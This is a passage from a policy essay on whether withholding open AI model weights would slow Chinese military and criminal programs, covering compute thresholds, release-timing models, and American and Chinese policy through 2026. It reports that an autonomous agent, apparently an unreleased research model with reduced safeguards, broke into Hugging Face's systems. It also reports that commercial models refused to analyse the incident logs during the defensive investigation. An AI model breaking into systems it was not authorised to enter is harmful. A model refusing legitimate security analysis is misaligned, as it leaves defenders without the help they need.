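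Advocates of restriction can reply that general models matter more in the long run because they can speed up research, including research on narrow models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes a warning from the American and British AI institutes about agents that could "aid the development of AI systems specialized to cause harm". It also quotes Google DeepMind's concern that models which accelerate AI progress could help other powerful models spread. A military could have such an agent design, train and test a better ship recogniser, then move on to the next problem. AVIC's jamming experiment, in which Llama 2 helped train a narrow program, was a modest early example.

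General models can also act on their own across many kinds of task, unlike a model that only recognises ships. Scher and colleagues worry most about a feedback loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems within months or a few years. They want governments to act before anyone trains such a system.

This is a good reason to treat general models as the greater long-term danger. But the argument is separate from the record of Chinese military use, because the Llama models in that record were far too weak to run a research programme. It applies to the most capable models of 2026 and their successors, so a rule based on it would need to focus on them.

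### Which side of the line was ChatBIT's base on?

LLaMA-13B, the probable base of ChatBIT, could attempt questions on almost any subject, so it was a general model by Aguirre's definition. A rule based on generality alone would have kept its weights closed, but most of the proposed limits on computation would have allowed their release.

| Proposal | Relevant line | LLaMA-13B (7.8 × 10²² operations) |
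|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Approval from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Training allowed with approval |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | "Low-concern" below 10²⁴ | "Low-concern" |
| Future of Life Institute's 2023 framework | Third level from 10²⁶ | First or second level |

The bill's wording appears in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) sets no requirements for models as harmless as a 2018 language model or a program that only plays chess. Its second level, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, requires registration and safety audits. LLaMA-13B was much better than a 2018 language model, so regulators would have had to judge whether it belonged in the second level.

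Inspectors would probably have approved LLaMA-13B under the MIRI draft, because Meta's methods were conventional and, according to Scher and colleagues, models trained with about 10²² operations have so far appeared harmless. The inspectors would also have ruled on the training run, not on whether Meta could publish the model.

The draft would not have stopped the next step, fine-tuning on military data, either. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, about 25,000 times what one pass through ChatBIT's military dialogues probably took. It would also let owners keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring, the number a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025.

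Even the largest Llama model in the 2024 military papers would have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Meta trained that model, Llama 2-70B, on two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. NORINCO's researchers chose it for their simulated forces. DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) and Llama 3.3 70B (6.3 × 10²⁴) would have exceeded the threshold. A computation limit low enough to ban the model ChatBIT was built on would have had to cover training runs that cost about $270,000, which many universities and small companies can afford.

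## Would withholding the weights have kept these programs behind?

Withholding Llama would probably have delayed Chinese military programs by only a few months in 2023 and, in most cases, not at all by late 2024. The case for withholding is stronger for the most capable models of 2026. In April Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, and about five months passed before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. How long such a delay lasts depends on whether only one company withholds its weights, a whole country does, or China does too. Its value depends on what defenders do with the time.

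### Published weights can't be taken back

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for restricting open-weight models but not banning them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that these models have "no undo button". They add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident as well as on purpose, since fine-tuning that looks harmless sometimes has that effect, and that standard tests often miss it. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They would let developers publish a model once there was credible evidence that its risks were manageable.

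In July 2026 a coalition of companies signed a joint statement defending open release, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is hosted on Microsoft's website. The companies acknowledge in it that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

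However, the permanence of a release only matters while the model offers something that a rival can't get elsewhere. A military laboratory that can download Kimi K3 has no use for LLaMA-13B, even though nobody can recall its weights.

That reply is weaker for criminals, who rarely have another way to get a capable model. In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House committee cites public reports that the hackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An old model also remains dangerous as long as targets leave old flaws unpatched.

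### Licences don't bind armies

Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military work on Llama as proof that licence terms are hard to enforce, since Meta's terms explicitly forbade military use. The ChatBIT case supports their conclusion that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than what the licence permits.

A developer can fail to keep its weights private, as Meta did with the first LLaMA. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can protect it better, but a rival with no open alternative has more reason to steal it. Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips increasingly force it to compete by illegitimate means. If he is right, American laboratories would face more attempts at theft if open releases ended.

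A rival laboratory can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, as the fraudulent Claude accounts show, but it still has to train a model of its own. Downloaded weights can run on an isolated military network as soon as someone installs them. Withholding weights therefore makes a rival do more work, even when it doesn't prevent the rival from gaining those abilities.

### Early models as training for engineers

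Advocates of restriction can also argue that the main benefit China got from Llama was experience. Chinese engineers learned to extend, fine-tune and run large models by working on Meta's, and 01.AI released a competitive model within five months of its founding. Suppose, for illustration, that without LLaMA every Chinese laboratory had started four months later and never made up the time. That would be a large addition to a gap that recent estimates put at three to eight months. The public record can't rule this out, because nobody has measured what engineers learned from Llama.

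But much of this knowledge was already public. Google had published the main parts of Llama's design, and Tsinghua University and Zhipu had trained a 130-billion-weight model before LLaMA existed. Late starters can also skip experiments that failed for others, so a delay in 2023 would probably have shrunk by 2026. Even if the argument is right about 2023, it gives little reason to withhold a similar model now, because Chinese engineers have already had the practice and the best American open model is weaker than the best Chinese one.

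### Small delays near a dangerous threshold

A five-month delay hardly matters for a chatbot that summarises news, but for a model that can break into computers, it may determine whether software companies fix flaws in their products before attackers find them. A lead of a few months could matter just as much if AI systems start developing better AI systems, a feedback loop that Scher and colleagues fear.

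American companies have already tried to use such a lead. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners through a program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC's sources said that by mid-July the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations received the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases.

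Commey calls this policy a defender-first window and calculates the chance that it works. Suppose that defenders put the model to use at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ a year, and the developer publishes the weights after τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before either of the other two events is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline values for defender speed (μ = 2.5) and adversary speed (λ = 0.95), a one-year window works about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), it works only 11% of the time, and lengthening the window hardly helps.

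In the Mythos case, anyone who depended on public weights waited about five months. A defender working at a rate of 2.5 a year would have had a 65% chance of finishing in that time, compared with 19% at a rate of 0.5 a year. Nobody has published the real rate. Commey notes that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, had begun to receive and rank reports but gave no figures on how quickly repairs followed.

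This is a good argument for withholding some models in 2026, but it doesn't apply to the Llama models in the military papers. ChatBIT answered questions about military subjects and was not near any dangerous threshold. It is weak evidence for closing today's frontier models, and people who cite it for that purpose have a better argument available.

### What the restricting side loses

The signatories of the July statement argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also warn that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

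Cybersecurity Dive initially counted 76 companies behind the statement, and more than 200 organisations had signed by August. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, for example, sell the chips or computing services used to run other people's models. EdgeRunner, which built its military assistant on gpt-oss, also signed. OpenAI and Google were on the August list, but Anthropic was not.

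An incident that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 supports the claim about defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems. OpenAI later identified the main cause as one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves.

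Commey points out that the incident was not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how often commercial models refuse such work. A defender could also have run a vetted copy of a closed model on its own servers, without anyone publishing the weights. The case is therefore better evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves than that everyone should have such models.

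Withholding American weights would also hurt researchers. The experiments on random rewards and on the Countdown puzzle required models that academics could retrain. Without Llama, academics could still have used Qwen, but they could not have discovered that the two models respond so differently to the same training.

### What Commey's model says about a release

Commey uses the same waiting times to estimate how much a release adds to each group's abilities. A rival uses whichever route to a substitute comes through first. If substitutes arrive at a combined rate of λ a year, the chance that the rival still has none after t years is e^(−λt). A release gives the rival the model for certain. If q is the model's usefulness to that rival, the release therefore adds

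q × e^(−λt)

to its expected capability at time t. The formula assumes that the rival can use the weights immediately.

Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, who have fewer ways to get a substitute. These rates give the following shares of q.

| Time after release | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
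|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |

On these numbers, a release helps defenders more than adversaries at every date if the model is equally useful to both. But it gives adversaries most of the model's value for the first six months, the period that most worries advocates of restriction.

Commey calls the rates illustrative and has not estimated them from data. The waits for Chinese equivalents of Llama suggest a faster rate for Chinese laboratories. An average wait of three to seven months would mean 1.7 to 4 substitutes a year. At those rates, the release of LLaMA would have added 14% to 42% of its usefulness after six months, and at most 3% after two years. These few waits are weak evidence of an average rate, but they suggest Llama's advantage to these laboratories faded quickly.

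The calculation doesn't by itself justify release. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after one year. Releasing an AI model that is five times as useful for attack as for defence can also help adversaries more, even when they have quicker access to substitutes. A small criminal group with almost no access to substitutes gains nearly all of q.

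Commey also compares four policies by their overall benefits and harms. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for about 1.7 years and then publish it with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, keeping the model closed is third, and release with minimal restrictions is worst. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, keeping the model closed was best in 18% of them, and in 32% when the assumptions ranged more widely. These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose, not the probability that keeping the model closed is best.

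The case for keeping a model closed depended more on casual misuse than on state rivals. Closing the model was the best policy in only 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was lowest, but in 38% when it was highest. The share varied less with how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes, from 13% when they were fastest to 25% when they were slowest. The PLA's use of Llama is therefore not the most relevant evidence for closing models, at least in this calculation. When a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding another model doesn't reduce what it can do. Closing the model is then justified only if the other misuse it prevents outweighs what defenders lose.

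Commey's simple rates also leave out shocks that affect several routes at once. Tighter controls on chips could slow both Chinese companies' development of their own models and their distillation of American ones. If Beijing stopped open releases, the rest of the world would lose several routes at the same time.

### Who would have to withhold?

How long withholding weights delays a program depends on which developers take part. Suppose, using invented rates, that a PLA laboratory could get a substitute from another American company at a rate of 1 a year, from a Chinese company at 1.5, or by its own work at 0.5. A laboratory in a third country, such as Russia, has the same outside sources but can build its own at only 0.25. The average wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates for the sources still available.

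| Who withholds | Average wait, PLA laboratory | Average wait, third-country laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | 4 months | 4 months |
| All American companies | 6 months | 7 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | 6 months | 48 months |

Closing a route delays a program substantially only if no other easy route remains. The PLA laboratory's wait does not increase in the last row because a Chinese company that stops publishing its weights can still give them to the PLA. An agreement against publication would therefore mainly hold back Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminals. To slow the PLA, an agreement would have to limit training, as the MIRI draft does. Theft would weaken even the strongest agreement. If the third-country laboratory could also steal a model at a rate of 0.25 a year, its average wait would fall from 48 months to 24.

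Llama's record shows that one company can achieve little by withholding its weights. If Meta had withheld LLaMA, a Chinese laboratory could have used Falcon-40B from Abu Dhabi three months later. When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark closed in April 2026, Chinese companies continued to publish models that were better than any American open model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese developers behind these models, so the supply doesn't depend on any one of them.

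The United States could have done more to limit the supply of open weights in 2023, when Llama was the best open model family and the alternatives were weaker or harder to run. By 2025 it could no longer have cut off the supply, because most of the important open releases were Chinese.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's two most advanced models shows both the power and the drawbacks of national control. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise that allied governments that lost access had no contractual remedy. The best open alternatives are Chinese. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In early July, only trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

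The United States and China have never had an agreement against publishing weights, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work. It would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see when a company posts a model online. But a government could let a model "leak" and deny responsibility, and the agreement would have to include other countries that can train strong models, such as France.

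### Would Beijing stop its own companies?

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has not decided whether to. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement. Webster points out that Xi turned next to the need for security and control, and that Chinese law gives equal weight to development and security. He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the models' risks unacceptable.

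China gains a lot from open releases. Webster lists foreign goodwill, more customers for Chinese cloud services, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Open release also lets foreign users run the models on their own hardware, which helps Chinese companies short of chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds an industrial motive, because cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories and logistics networks, which generate useful data in turn. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a more deliberate plan, in which the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

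Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the platforms where people could organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, makes a similar point in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*. He says that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide they are too dangerous to release.

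In June and early July, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, The Straits Times reported. Two of its sources said that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-tier system in which developers would register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay off the public internet or inside China.

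These proposals would only partly suit restriction advocates. A Chinese rule that kept the best models in China would deny them to foreign armies, criminals and American companies, but not to the PLA. Beijing also seems to be acting partly to protect Chinese technology from foreigners, so it might impose such limits without an agreement and then exempt friendly states.

The talks have not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

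### American policy since 2024

The United States has never had a general ban on publishing model weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study the question, and in July 2024 its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended no restrictions for the time being. Alan Davidson, who led the agency, told the Associated Press, "We recognize the importance of open systems" (Fortune, 2024). The agency advised the government to keep watching for evidence that would justify restrictions later.

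In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, even though Reuters had reported on ChatBIT two months earlier. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, since a licence could not keep that level of ability from anyone.

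The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. Two months later, its AI Action Plan supported open-weight models while calling for stronger enforcement of chip controls. Commey observes that this combination may slow the training of future Chinese models, but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

By 2026 the debate was more about whether Americans should use Chinese weights than whether they should publish their own. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

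After Kimi K3 launched in July, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios reporting, lists milder options, including limits on government purchases and official cybersecurity warnings. The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, though the article also describes it as a way to block American access to the company's technology. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model.

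The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that some advocates of open models fear this approach could restrict open models built without distillation. The July statement, published two days later, asks policymakers to punish unlawful extraction without restricting distillation as a technique, to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

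In September a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) describes the idea as a way to "name and shame" companies without new restrictions.

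### American companies on Chinese models

Airbnb would be one of the companies affected, since its customer service agent runs on Qwen. DoorDash, the food delivery company, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, have also used Chinese open models. Smalley reports that the three companies use them for work including customer assistance, programming and inventory. Using these models is legal, and some executives advertise it. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has promoted Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a summary on Slashdot. DoorDash and Coinbase both signed the July statement.

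The House committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies wanted. They compare the situation to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. They argue that a model may be harder to remove than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

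The comparison with Huawei is weaker on control, because Huawei could update or service its equipment remotely, whereas Alibaba can't reach a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The developer can influence users only through what it trained into the weights, such as political bias or a hidden weakness, and through the terms of its next release. The committees note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

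Withholding American weights would make this dependence worse. The committees' first set of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", calls for the opposite. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have likewise asked the president to back low-cost American models.

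The PLA could download an American alternative too. But the model would only have to match Kimi or Qwen in quality and price to win back companies such as Airbnb, and a PLA laboratory can already use both of those. A model well ahead of every Chinese one, particularly at hacking or AI research, would help the laboratory much more. An American program could therefore publish models that compete with China's best while withholding any that are far better, though it would have to revise that limit with each Chinese release.
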